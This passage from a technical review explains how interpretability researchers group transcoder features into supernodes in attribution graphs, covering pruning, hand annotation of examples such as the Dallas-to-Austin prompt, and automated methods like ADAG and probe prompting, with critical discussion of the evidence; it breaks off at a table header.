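Many features in a general dictionary respond to punctuation or formatting, and they clutter any graph that includes them. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, therefore chose the features before linking them. They ran a biology textbook through a Gemma model and used history and geology textbooks for contrast. They favoured features that were more active in biology or concentrated in particular parts of the book. They then used an automated judge to check, from example sentences, whether each candidate's concept was visible, belonged to biology and was distinctive.

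They linked the remaining features in two ways. One graph uses the Jaccard index of the sentences, paragraphs or chapters in which two features appear. The other follows computation from layer 20 to layer 21 through a transcoder. For source feature $a$, transcoder feature $k$ and target feature $b$, the evidence on one token is

$$E_{a,b,k} = g_a\,(d_a\cdot r_k)^+\; t_k\; (e_b\cdot w_k)^+\, g_b$$

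Here $g_a$ and $g_b$ are 1 when the source and target features fire, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The transcoder feature has activation $t_k$, reads along direction $r_k$ and writes along direction $w_k$. The vector $d_a$ is the source's decoder vector, and $e_b$ holds the target's encoder weights. The plus sign sets negative values to zero. A language model then wrote a label for each link based on sentences that support it.

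In the first graph, features of different chapters occupied different regions, and four subchapters on the respiratory system were partly separated. This checks the graph against an outside source, but the check is not fully independent because the filter had already favoured features concentrated in particular chapters.

The transcoder links have a different weakness. A target feature may fire at layer 21 because information already present at layer 20 carried over. The formula would still attribute the firing to the transcoder feature if that feature writes in a similar direction. Ablating the source feature on that sentence and measuring whether the target weakens would show whether the link is real.

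## Grouping features by hand in circuit graphs

Clustering a whole dictionary puts each feature in the same group on every prompt. In an attribution graph, researchers usually group features for one prompt at a time, so a feature can belong to different groups on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features into supernodes this way, by hand. Later methods try to automate the grouping by comparing what features do or what they mean.

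### What pruning keeps

A cross-layer transcoder typically has on the order of a hundred active features per token, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning removes most of the nodes and reduces the number of edges about 500-fold.

To choose which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of one node on another along paths of any length is

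$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the output gets 10% of its input directly from feature X and 40% from feature Y, and Y gets half of its own input from X. X's total influence on the output is then 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. The researchers keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of all influence on the output, and then prune the edges in a similar way. They chose the cutoffs by hand.

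Two scores measure how much a graph explains. **Completeness** is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens in the graph, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The rest comes from reconstruction errors or nodes the researcher left out. **Replacement** is the share of influence that travels all the way from the prompt's tokens to the output through features in the graph.

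The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score. Suppose a chain runs from a token through two features to the output, and each node supplies 80% of the next node's input, with errors supplying the rest. Completeness is then 0.80, while replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", the cutoff had these effects:

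| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can read 55 nodes one by one, but graphs for longer prompts often have hundreds left after pruning. Even a small graph can be hard to follow, because one concept is usually spread over several features and each feature receives many small inputs. One feature may also affect another along several paths, some positive and some negative. Pruning more heavily doesn't fix this, because it removes nodes with little influence, whether or not they duplicate others.

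Pruning can also remove a concept because the dictionary has split it into many features. A single feature with 5% of the influence would rank near the top and be kept, but if fifty features shared that 5% equally, each would have 0.1%, and all fifty might fall below the cutoff. An annotator who sees only the pruned graph could not group them.

### Three features for "digital"

The paper's main example is a made-up acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", an 18-layer research model continues with "DAG". Three features fire on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with D. The three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers put them in one supernode.

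Grouping features this way makes the graph small enough to describe. Features for each word activate features for saying that word's first letter in the right position. These features activate a "say DAG" group, which raises the output's score. Other groups represent being inside an acronym.

The grouping is well justified for this prompt, but the three features aren't necessarily duplicates. On a prompt where the model has to predict whether a word is capitalised, their difference in case could matter, and they might belong in separate groups.

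Ameisen and colleagues had no fixed rule for forming supernodes. Depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate, they grouped features that

- fire in similar contexts,
- have similar relations to input tokens or similar effects on output tokens, or
- have similar incoming or outgoing edges in the graph.

They also generally wanted the members of a group to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. A supernode formed this way can contain near-duplicates, features for related concepts, or features that share little besides their role on one prompt.

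The Michael Jordan supernode, from the graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model completes with "basketball", groups features that respond to different things. Some respond to "Michael", and one in the first layer already detects the full name. Others respond to other celebrities, and some fire on both Michael Jordan and unrelated concepts, including one that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan.

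The researchers included such features because they share something relevant to the prompt. Together, they promote features related to basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". This supports treating them as one step in the computation, but it doesn't show that the "synergy" feature represents Michael Jordan in general. Permanently merging the grouped features or averaging their decoder vectors would be hard to justify.

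### Why one step involves many features

Circuit graphs often contain many features with similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that a single feature is often best understood as part of one component of the mechanism, and that a group of similar features captures the component more fully.

One test used twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature fired on all twelve, as a general feature for saying "during" should. In a transcoder with 300,000 features, one feature fired on six of the prompts. In the largest transcoder, with 30 million features, almost half of the "during" features fired on only one. The model is the same in both cases, so at least some of this narrowness is an artifact of dictionary size. A smaller transcoder would have broader features but capture less of the computation.

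The narrow features also make graphs hard to compare. Two prompts may activate different "during" features, so a supernode from one graph may have no members in the other, even if the model does the same thing on both prompts.

Repetition across layers has a different cause. The activation vectors in many models grow longer from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information that later layers need. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer had a seven-step path in which every feature was for Copenhagen. Such repeated features reflect something the model does, so it makes sense to group them. A cross-layer transcoder often groups them automatically, because one of its features can write to many layers. On this prompt, it reduced the path to features in the first layer.

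That simplification can hide part of the mechanism. In the graph with separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this exchange. Grouping all the Copenhagen features into one supernode by hand would also hide the order of the steps.

Often nobody knows whether overlapping features come from the model or the transcoder. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how models predict a rhyme for "bent". Some features are for words ending in "-ent", while others promote endings such as "-nt", "-en" and "-es". The model may combine several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split one rule into pieces. Grouping the features as "rhymes with bent" makes the graph easier to read in either case, but doesn't show which explanation is right.

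### Why automatic clustering fell short

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by the graph's edge weights. They report that no automatic method covered the range of groupings they needed, but give no scores for these attempts.

Their examples suggest why. Decoder vectors are the same on every prompt, so they can't show that only the first letter of "digital" matters in this one. Edge weights depend on the prompt, and grouping by them would probably put the three "digital" features together. But features for one concept in early and late layers can have very different edges, since an early feature can influence a late one but not the reverse. Edges can also be similar for features a person would want to keep apart, such as those representing two pieces of evidence for the same answer.

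### Combining edges

After grouping the nodes, the researchers need one edge for each pair of supernodes. For a source group $S$ and a target group $T$, they compute

$$E(S \to T) = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} w_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} w_t}$$

The inner sum adds the edges $A'_{t,s}$ from all the source features to one target feature. The formula then averages these sums over the target features, weighting each sum by $w_t$. The paper calls this weight "frac_external", which suggests that it is the share of a feature's input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose two source features contribute 0.3 and 0.2 to one target feature, and 0.1 and 0 to another. With equal weights, the combined edge is (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3.

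This summary is misleading when the features in a group have effects of opposite sign. Suppose one source feature contributes +0.6 to a target and another contributes −0.5. Their signed sum is +0.1, which looks like a weak connection even though both features affect the target strongly. If the edges are absolute values, as in the pruning step, the sum is 1.1, which looks like strong support. Neither sum shows that the two effects oppose each other. The preference for grouping features with same-sign effects is meant to avoid this problem, but an annotator has to check the individual edges to apply it.

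### Suppressing a whole supernode

An attribution graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, so the researchers test it on the model itself. They usually multiply the activation of every feature in a supernode by −1, which reverses its contribution, and inject the changed contributions over a chosen range of layers. They hold the MLP outputs in that range at the changed values, keep the attention patterns from the original prompt, and recompute the later layers. They then measure how much the other supernodes and the output change.

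Reversing the features for a word in the acronym weakened the features for that word's first letter. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" group, as expected from the graph. On the basketball prompt, suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group had a large effect on the answer but a smaller effect on the other group. This is evidence that the two groups contribute to the answer along separate paths, as shown in the graph.

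Some of this agreement is almost guaranteed because, with attention frozen, a direct edge between two features is a fixed linear effect, so suppressing the first feature will nearly always change the second as predicted. We learn more from whether the change carries on to later features and the output. Ameisen and colleagues also tried different layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to get.

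The results also depend on the strength of the intervention. Suppressing the "say _A" group had little effect on the output at a strength of −1 but a visible effect at −5. This group has only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and it acts on the output indirectly. A weak effect doesn't show that a group's label is wrong, because it may reflect the group's size or its place in the graph.

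A successful test supports only the group as a whole. In the example with contributions of +0.6 and −0.5, reversing both features lowers the target's input by 0.2. Reversing only the first lowers it by 1.2, and reversing only the second raises it by 1.0. A group can also pass the test because of a single member.

Anthropic described a case in May 2026 that shows how easily this could happen. On a prompt asking for the colour of grass, two features fired on the same token. They had similar top contexts, and both promoted words related to green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature mainly connected to later features for hex codes, the numbers that represent colours in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the second feature, the answer changed to the code for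 blue.

An annotator could reasonably put both features in a "green" supernode. Suppressing it would probably change the answer about grass, which would seem to confirm the grouping even though one of the features had no visible effect.

The researchers then collected ten sets of three to five similar-looking features. In each set, only one feature changed the model's behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features to identify that one, and scored the rankings so that 0 was perfect and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.446 when given the features' contexts and output tokens. Adding the later features that each one connects to improved the score to 0.355. The sets were chosen to be difficult, but these results are a good reason to test the features in a group individually when a claim depends on them.

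### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A well-known test case for grouping is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin", a model can first work out that the state is Texas, which the prompt never mentions. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) traced this prompt in Gemma 2 2B with *circuit-tracer*, their open-source library for making attribution graphs, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features. They labelled and grouped the important features by hand.

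Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe the result as 21 features in five supernodes, with a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The saved graph is slightly messier. One of the 21 features appears at two tokens, which makes 22 feature nodes, and three of these are outside any supernode. The other 19 are grouped as follows:

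| Supernode | Nodes | Token | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 5 | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| State | 2 | "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| Preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" | 18, 19 |
| Capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

The feature that appears twice is in the Texas group at the token "Dallas" but in no group at the token "is". A supernode therefore groups features at particular tokens, and the same feature can have a different role elsewhere in the prompt.

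A replacement score of 0.30 means that only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through the selected features, so the annotation leaves out most of the computation. The scores also can't show whether the grouping is right. They depend only on which nodes are in the graph, so shuffling the same features among the five groups would leave both scores unchanged.

Interventions provide better evidence for the Texas group. Hanna and colleagues also traced a prompt about Oakland and found a group of California features. They multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This shows that the groups carry information about the state, though the intervention was strong and did not test the six Texas features separately.

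Birardi and Paulo tested the annotation on prompts about cities in the other 49 states. They suppressed features for the original city, state or capital and amplified the matching features from the human-annotated Dallas graph. This changed the answer to "Austin" for 38 of the 49 states, while using random features from the same layers changed it for none. They tried several combinations of groups for each state and counted a success if any combination worked. No human annotation existed for the other states, so they used automatically made groups for the suppressed features.

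### Time and the annotator's expectations

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that fully annotating a graph takes one to two researcher-hours.

They also measured how coherent human groups are, using 15 annotated graphs for Gemma 2 2B. Annotators had sorted an average of about 34 features per graph into 6.6 groups. A language model wrote a description of each group from the descriptions of its features. Given this description and ten features, a model picked out the one that belonged to the group 67% of the time, compared with 22% for random groups and 10% for guessing.

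So human groups are far from arbitrary, but their members are often hard to recognise. Some of these misses may be annotation errors. Others are expected, because annotators also use the prompt and the surrounding graph, while the feature descriptions come mainly from text that activates each feature. A group like the Michael Jordan supernode would do poorly on this test even if it were a good account of that prompt.

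Annotators can choose which features matter, which is useful, but their hypotheses can then influence the evidence they collect. The website Neuronpedia hosts these graphs, and its blog, *The Residual Stream*, describes users building a subgraph based on their hypotheses and then steering its supernodes. Someone who expects the model to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin will look for Texas features, group them and suppress them. If the answer changes, the expected path seems confirmed. But Lindsey and colleagues found that Gemma also uses shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin, and an annotator could easily leave these out.

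Labels can be wrong even in simple tasks. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they plotted each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found several mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, they had mislabeled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. These two kinds of feature belong to different steps of the calculation, but the wrong label could have led the researchers to put them in the same supernode. Such mistakes are harder to find for most concepts in language, which have no complete set of inputs to plot.

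Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping process somewhat subjective and did not measure the coherence of their supernodes, leaving readers to judge it. To check how much the grouping matters, two people could group the same graph independently and repeat the suppression tests with each grouping. If the conclusions differed, the claimed mechanism would depend on who grouped the features.

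## Grouping circuit features by what they do

Grouping by hand depends on the annotator, and clustering by individual edges can separate features that have the same role in different layers. Two automatic methods compare each feature's overall behaviour instead. ADAG, a pipeline from April 2026, identifies which prompt tokens drive a node and which output tokens it promotes. Probe prompting records the words on which each feature fires across a few related prompts.

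### Input and output profiles

ADAG's nodes are neurons rather than dictionary features (a later section covers what that implies), but the calculation would work for either. The calculation uses gradients, which measure how much one number changes when another changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the second number's current value gives that number's contribution to the first.

For a node with activation $m_i$, the contribution from prompt token $t$ is

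$$a_i(t) = \sum_d x_d^{(t)}\, \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial x_d^{(t)}}$$

where $x^{(t)}$ is the vector with which the model starts processing that token. The node's own contribution to the score $y_k$ of output token $k$ is

$$c_i(k) = m_i\, \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial m_i}$$

The values $a_i(t)$ for all prompt tokens form the input profile, and the values $c_i(k)$ for all candidate outputs form the output profile. The two profiles together make up the node's attribution profile. ADAG leaves the start-of-text marker out of the input profile because most of the attribution in later layers goes to that marker and gives little information about the prompt.

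Neither profile includes the nodes in between, so an early node and a late node can have matching profiles even if they share no neighbours in the graph. Lack of shared neighbours was a problem for clustering by edges.

To compare nodes $i$ and $j$ on prompt $p$, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input profiles, $A_{ij}^{(p)}$, and of their output profiles, $C_{ij}^{(p)}$. It combines the two with a harmonic mean and averages the result over all $P$ prompts:

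$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{2\,A_{ij}^{(p)}\, C_{ij}^{(p)}}{A_{ij}^{(p)} + C_{ij}^{(p)}}$$

A harmonic mean only makes sense for nonnegative numbers, so a pair scores zero on a prompt if either cosine is zero or below.

Suppose the prompt tokens are "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and the candidate outputs are "Austin" and "Texas". Node A has input profile (0, 3, 4) and output profile (4, 3). Node C has input profile (0, 4, 3) and output profile (4, −3), so it promotes "Austin" but suppresses "Texas". Each vector has length 5, so the input cosine is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the output cosine is (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28. Their harmonic mean is 2 × 0.96 × 0.28 / (0.96 + 0.28), or about 0.43. If the same pair scored 0.87 on another prompt, its average over the two prompts would be 0.65.

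The table compares node A with node C and with two other nodes that have the same input profile as C. The fifth column shows a simple mean rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one of the alternatives ADAG tested.

| Node compared with A | Output profile | Input cosine | Output cosine | Simple mean, rescaled | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| C | (4, −3) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
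| D | (−4, −3) | 0.96 | −1 | 0.49 | 0 |

Node D has exactly the opposite effect to A, but the simple mean still gives them a moderate similarity score because they respond to the same words. The harmonic mean prevents a good match on one profile from making up for a bad match on the other.

ADAG then applies spectral clustering to the similarities. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$, the algorithm computes

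$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

and takes the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. These give every node $k$ coordinates, and nodes with strong links to each other get similar ones. An ordinary clustering method, k-means, then sorts the nodes into $k$ groups by these coordinates.

Each neuron belongs to one group for all prompts and token positions, whereas a feature's group in the hand-annotated Dallas graph could depend on the token.

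### ADAG on questions about state capitals

The developers tested the clustering on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" With 16 groups, 0.1% of the feature pairs that shared a group had opposing effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means. Avoiding mixed groups makes combined edges easier to trust. However, the harmonic mean gives a score of zero to pairs with opposing output profiles, so a low rate of mixing is close to what the method optimises. The result shows that the clustering works as designed, but it does not show whether the groups match steps in the model's computation.

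The silhouette scores, which compare how close each node is to its own group and to the nearest other group, were weak. A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means many nodes lie close to a boundary. Weak scores suggest that the nodes vary gradually in their behaviour and that some of the boundaries between groups are arbitrary. The method also can't determine the number of groups, so the developers chose it by hand, using 16 for this comparison and 64 for the full analysis of the capitals questions.

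Ablation gives more independent evidence. On the Dallas question, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting one of the 64 groups to zero at a time had these effects:

| Label of the group set to zero | Most likely answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Capital city first token | "Texas" 93.4%, "Oklahoma" 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | "Austin" 52.7%, "Oklahoma" 22.1%, "Atlanta" 11.8% |
| Not southern capitals (an inhibitory group) | "Austin" 98.4% |
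| Hawaii Hilo | "Austin" 96.5% |

Most other groups had about as little effect as the Hawaii one, so switching off an arbitrary group of neurons does not usually affect the answer much. Without the "capital city first token" group, which promotes capitals, the model again named the state on another question, answering "California" instead of "Sacramento". This consistency is good evidence for keeping the group across prompts.

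The "Dallas Texas" group is harder to accept as one step. Earlier researchers who annotated the same circuit by hand put Dallas and Texas in separate groups. A node that detects "Dallas" and a node that represents Texas both depend on the word "Dallas" and both help produce "Austin", so their profiles could easily match even though one comes before the other in the chain of reasoning. Leaving out intermediate nodes lets ADAG group features across layers but can also hide the step from city to state, which is the main reason researchers study this prompt.

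ADAG also uses a language model to describe each group's inputs and outputs separately. Each description is scored by how well another model can predict the group's behaviour from it. For eight groups made by hand, ADAG's descriptions averaged 0.774 for inputs and 0.812 for outputs, compared with 0.779 and 0.648 for an expert's. ADAG had an advantage, since its score was the best of 20 attempts. The short labels are less reliable than these averages suggest. Group 14, for instance, is labelled "Huntington state names" in one list of results and "West North" in another.

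### Four roles from a few related prompts

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) introduced probe prompting, which starts from a finished attribution graph. A language model lists the concepts the original prompt involves and writes four or five short probe prompts about them. For the Dallas prompt, these include "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method then measures every selected feature on every probe.

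The most important measurement is the peak token, the one on which the feature fires most strongly. The method distinguishes content words, such as "Texas", from function words, such as "is" and "the", using a fixed list of 87 English function words. It also measures how concentrated the activation is:

$$\text{sparsity ratio} = \frac{\text{peak} - \text{mean}}{\text{peak}}$$

A feature that fires on only one of ten tokens has a ratio of 0.9. One feature in layer 7 fired on every token of "A major city in Delaware, USA is Wilmington", with a peak of 41.3 and a mean of about 31.4, so its ratio was only 0.24.

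Fixed rules then assign each feature a role. The method checks them in this order and stops at the first match:

| Role | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dictionary: detects one particular word | The same peak token in at least 80% of probes, and no other peak tokens |
| Say X: promotes an output | Layer 7 or later, at least 90% confidence that the peaks are on function words, and a peak on function words that exceeds the peak on content words by at least half of the overall peak |
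| Relationship: fires across a whole phrase | Median sparsity ratio below 0.45 |
| Concept: responds to several related words | Layer 3 or earlier, or at least half of the peaks on content words, or a function-word margin below half |

A feature that matches none of the rules goes into a review category, which the later analysis excludes.

Feature 9574 in layer 11 shows how this works. It comes from the graph for "The company that makes Oracle Database was founded by", where it fires at 22.4 on "by". On the five probes it responded as follows:

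| Probe prompt | Visible activation |
|---|---|
| A famous product is Oracle Database | None |
| A major technology company is Oracle | None |
| The founder of Oracle is Larry Ellison | 2.6 on "is" |
| The person who started and created a company is called the founder | 3.1 on "is" |
| The person who established a company is its founder | 2.3 on "is" |

The feature peaks on "is" in three of the five probes, or 60%, which is below the 80% needed for the dictionary role. It qualifies as a "say X" feature because it is in a late enough layer and all its visible peaks are on a function word. The method takes X to be the nearest content word within seven tokens, searching forward from words like "is" and backward from "of". The feature gets the name "Say (founder)" and joins any other features with the same role and name in a supernode.

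The name fits the probes better than it fits the original prompt. The feature fires about seven times as strongly on "by", where the next word should be a founder's name, not the word "founder". The order of the rules also matters, because as published they would classify a late feature that peaked on "is" in all five probes as a detector of the word "is", even if it promoted an answer.

The exact thresholds seem to matter little. Shifting any one of them by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of about 8,000 features. It is less certain that there are really four kinds of feature. Clustering the same measurements without the rules produced between 8 and 13 groups, depending on the method. The boundaries between roles roughly matched those between groups, so the four roles are best seen as a coarse but usable summary.

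The function-word list also covers only English, so the method formed no sensible groups on a French prompt about the opposite of "petit" until the researchers added French function words.

### The Dallas graph, grouped automatically

At the chosen influence cutoff, the graph for the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B had 1,182 features. Probe prompting grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. The human annotation scored 0.70 on completeness and 0.30 on replacement, but it used only 22 feature nodes. The automatic grouping explains more of the graph mainly because it includes about 20 times as many features.

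Neither score depends on how the features are grouped. On a graph about Michael Jordan, Birardi grouped the same features in three ways: by probe prompting, by cosine similarity of their activations, and by layer and influence. The scores were 0.81 and 0.49 each time.

Birardi therefore also measured how alike the members of each group were. With probe prompting, 42.5% of the features peaked on their group's most common peak token, compared with 18.3% for cosine clustering. Probe prompting uses peak tokens to form its groups, so we would expect it to do well on this test. A fairer comparison would use probe prompts that were not used to form the groups.

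The same feature can get different names on different prompts. The Dallas graph and a graph for Oakland, California, shared 119 features that were in supernodes of the same name and 29 that were in supernodes of different names. Of those 29, fifteen changed from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)" and four from "Texas" to "California". A feature named for Texas or its capital in one graph and for California or its capital in the other can't be specific to one state. It may promote capitals in general, or respond to any state, and get its name from whichever capital or state the probes mention. The name is accurate for a single graph but shouldn't be used as the feature's permanent label.

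Across all pairs of US states, 76.6% of shared features stayed in the same supernode, 16.2% moved to the matching supernode for the new state, and 7.3% were in supernodes with unrelated names. For prompts about books, this last share was 39.7%, though that may be partly because literary names are hard to match automatically.

The whole process takes 14 to 24 minutes per graph on one graphics processor, compared with one to two hours by hand.

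### Swapping one state for another

The first version of probe prompting had no interventions, so nobody knew whether the groups affected the model as their names suggested. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) addressed this with more than 45,000 swap tests.

In a swap, the researchers run the model on a prompt about one state and try to make it give the capital of another. To swap California for Texas in the Oakland prompt, for example, they multiply the activations of features in California groups by −2 and amplify features from Texas groups in the Dallas graph by a factor of 20. They don't freeze attention, so the model can respond to the change as it normally would. The swap succeeds if the model's output contains "Austin".

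Each graph has groups for what the prompt mentions (the city), what the model must infer (the state) and the answer (the capital). The researchers tried swapping these groups in all seven combinations: singly, in pairs and all together. When a swap failed, they also searched for a better amplification strength. They counted a pair of states as a success if any of these settings worked.

With Dallas as the target, the automatic groups redirected the model from 40 of the 49 other states, and the human-annotated groups did so from 38. Both used the same seven combinations and the same search. When the researchers kept the human-chosen features but shuffled their labels at random, redirection failed from every state. The shuffled version had as many attempts, so the number of attempts alone can't explain the successes. It also used the same features, which suggests that the annotator had labeled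 them correctly.

Automatic groups suppressed the original state in both cases, so the comparison is only between two sets of target groups. It doesn't show how well human groups would do if they were used for both the original state and the target.

The two sets reached similar results, but human-annotated swaps amplified an average of four features, while automatic ones amplified 96.5. Successful human-annotated swaps also tended to work at a lower strength, with a median factor of 2.0 compared with 4.1 for the automatic ones. The automatic groups may contain many features that contribute little.

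### Results beyond Dallas

The researchers repeated the test on all ordered pairs of states and on three other kinds of fact: the author of the book in which a character appears, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of a painting's artist.

| Kind of fact | Pairs | All three kinds of group, fixed strength | Best setting for each pair | Random features, best of several tries |
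|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Choosing the best setting for each pair more than doubled the success rate for states and raised it more than tenfold for books. The 72.8% therefore measures how often some combination of the groups can redirect the model, not how often a method fixed in advance would succeed. The success rate for states was 43.6% when using only the state and capital groups, at the same strength for every pair.

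The random features came from outside the named groups and matched the automatic groups in number and layer. They had a similar advantage, because the researchers took the best of three random draws and ran the same search for strength. The published numbers for this control don't quite agree, since another comparison gives random features a success rate of 4.6% per draw for states, and taking the best of three draws can't reduce that to 0.7%. But even at 4.6% per draw, three draws would reach at most about 14%, still far below 72.8%.

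Another control used the features with the most influence on the answer, without labels. On the Dallas test, amplifying the top 100 together redirected the model from six states, and amplifying the top 200 redirected it from one. In an earlier run, the researchers kept the automatic labels on the top 200 features and tried the same seven combinations, which worked for 82% of states. Both runs used the same features, so the gain must have come from choosing among labelled subsets or from having more attempts.

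The success rate seems to depend on which groups are combined. Adding the city groups to the state and capital groups lowered it from 43.6% to 31.5%. For books, adding the character groups to the book and author groups lowered it from 66.7% to 5.6%. The researchers think that the city and character groups represent the model's input, while the others represent what it should output next. If so, there is good reason to keep these groups separate, even though they all relate to the same fact.

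Results were much worse for paintings. The answer is a painter's first name, such as "Claude" or "Pablo", which has many uses outside art, and the groups for a painter's full name and first name overlap. The graphs for paintings also had more nodes that the transcoder could not explain. In a smaller comparison of 56 pairs, the automatic groups succeeded for 16.1% and the most influential features for 7.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

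### What a successful swap says about the members

A successful swap shows that a set of features, amplified together, carries enough information to steer the model to one particular answer. This is better evidence than suppression alone, because an answer is easy to remove, whereas producing a specific new one seems to require the right features. For states, suppressing random features removed the original answer in 83.4% of attempts, compared with 92.8% for the named groups. For books, random features removed it more often than the named groups did. These interventions were large and also amplified other features, so the numbers don't apply directly to the gentler tests on hand-made supernodes.

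As with suppressing a supernode, the result applies to the whole set, and some members may contribute nothing. The researchers tried smaller sets when the target was Facebook's founder. The full set of 67 features worked for some source companies, but the top one, three, five or ten by influence never did, at any strength they tried. This does not show that all 67 were needed, because they didn't test sizes between ten and 67 or sets chosen in another way.

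A group's label can be wrong even when the group has a strong and fairly specific effect. When the researchers swapped Vermont for Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. They concluded that the "Kansas" features seem to represent cities in Kansas. When they swapped Windows for the virtual reality company Oculus, the model's most likely continuation was "Rift", an Oculus product, instead of the company's founder, Palmer Luckey. They had amplified only groups labelled as the company, but these seem to have represented its products.

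A swap also doesn't show why a group has so many members. Sixty features with the same name might be near-duplicates, narrow pieces of a broader feature, or steps that the model repeats across layers, and any of these could help produce "Austin" when amplified. To find out which members matter, one could remove them one at a time, or in random halves, and repeat the swap at a fixed strength. Training a second transcoder with a different seed and grouping its features with the same probes would help show how much of the grouping comes from the model and how much from the dictionary. If "Say (Austin)" had 60 members in one transcoder and 15 in the other, but both groups redirected the model equally well, the group's role would be reproducible even though its size was not.

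## Grouping circuit features by what they mean

ADAG and probe prompting group features by how they behave on chosen prompts. Two methods from 2026 instead compare the contexts in ordinary text where each feature fires most strongly. One has a language model describe the features and group the descriptions, and the other calculates a distance between the contexts. Both tend to produce groups that are easy to describe, but there is much less evidence that the features in a group serve the same function in the model.

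### A language model as the annotator

Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to annotate attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature left after pruning, GPT-5 mini receives the prompt, five text excerpts on which the feature fires strongly, and the output tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, then writes a label and a short description. On the Dallas prompt, it labelled one feature "Texas (state)". It labelled another "say capital city" because that feature fires on words such as "in" and "from" just before place names.

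GPT-5 mini then groups the descriptions in three passes:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, forms and names groups, and leaves out features that seem irrelevant.
2. It goes through the remaining features 50 at a time. It adds each one to an existing group or leaves it ungrouped, and only rarely starts a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

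In every pass it also receives the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens, so it can adjust the groups to the question. On the Dallas prompt it may merge the neighbouring southern states into one group but keep Texas separate. Its instructions are to use separate groups for features that represent a concept, features that promote the word for it, and features that suppress that word. Features for grammar or punctuation normally stay ungrouped.

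A heavily pruned graph with 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05 to annotate, and one with about 585 features costs about $0.60.

The pipeline ignores each feature's layer, token and connections in the graph, so it has no basis for treating the same feature differently at different tokens, as the human annotation of the Dallas graph did.

### Comparison with human groups

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with those in the 15 human-annotated graphs, using two detection tests that give a judge a description of each group. In the feature test, described earlier for human groups, the judge picks the one feature out of ten that belongs to the group. In the text test, the judge picks the five excerpts out of ten that activate features in the group.

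| Groups | Features per group | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|
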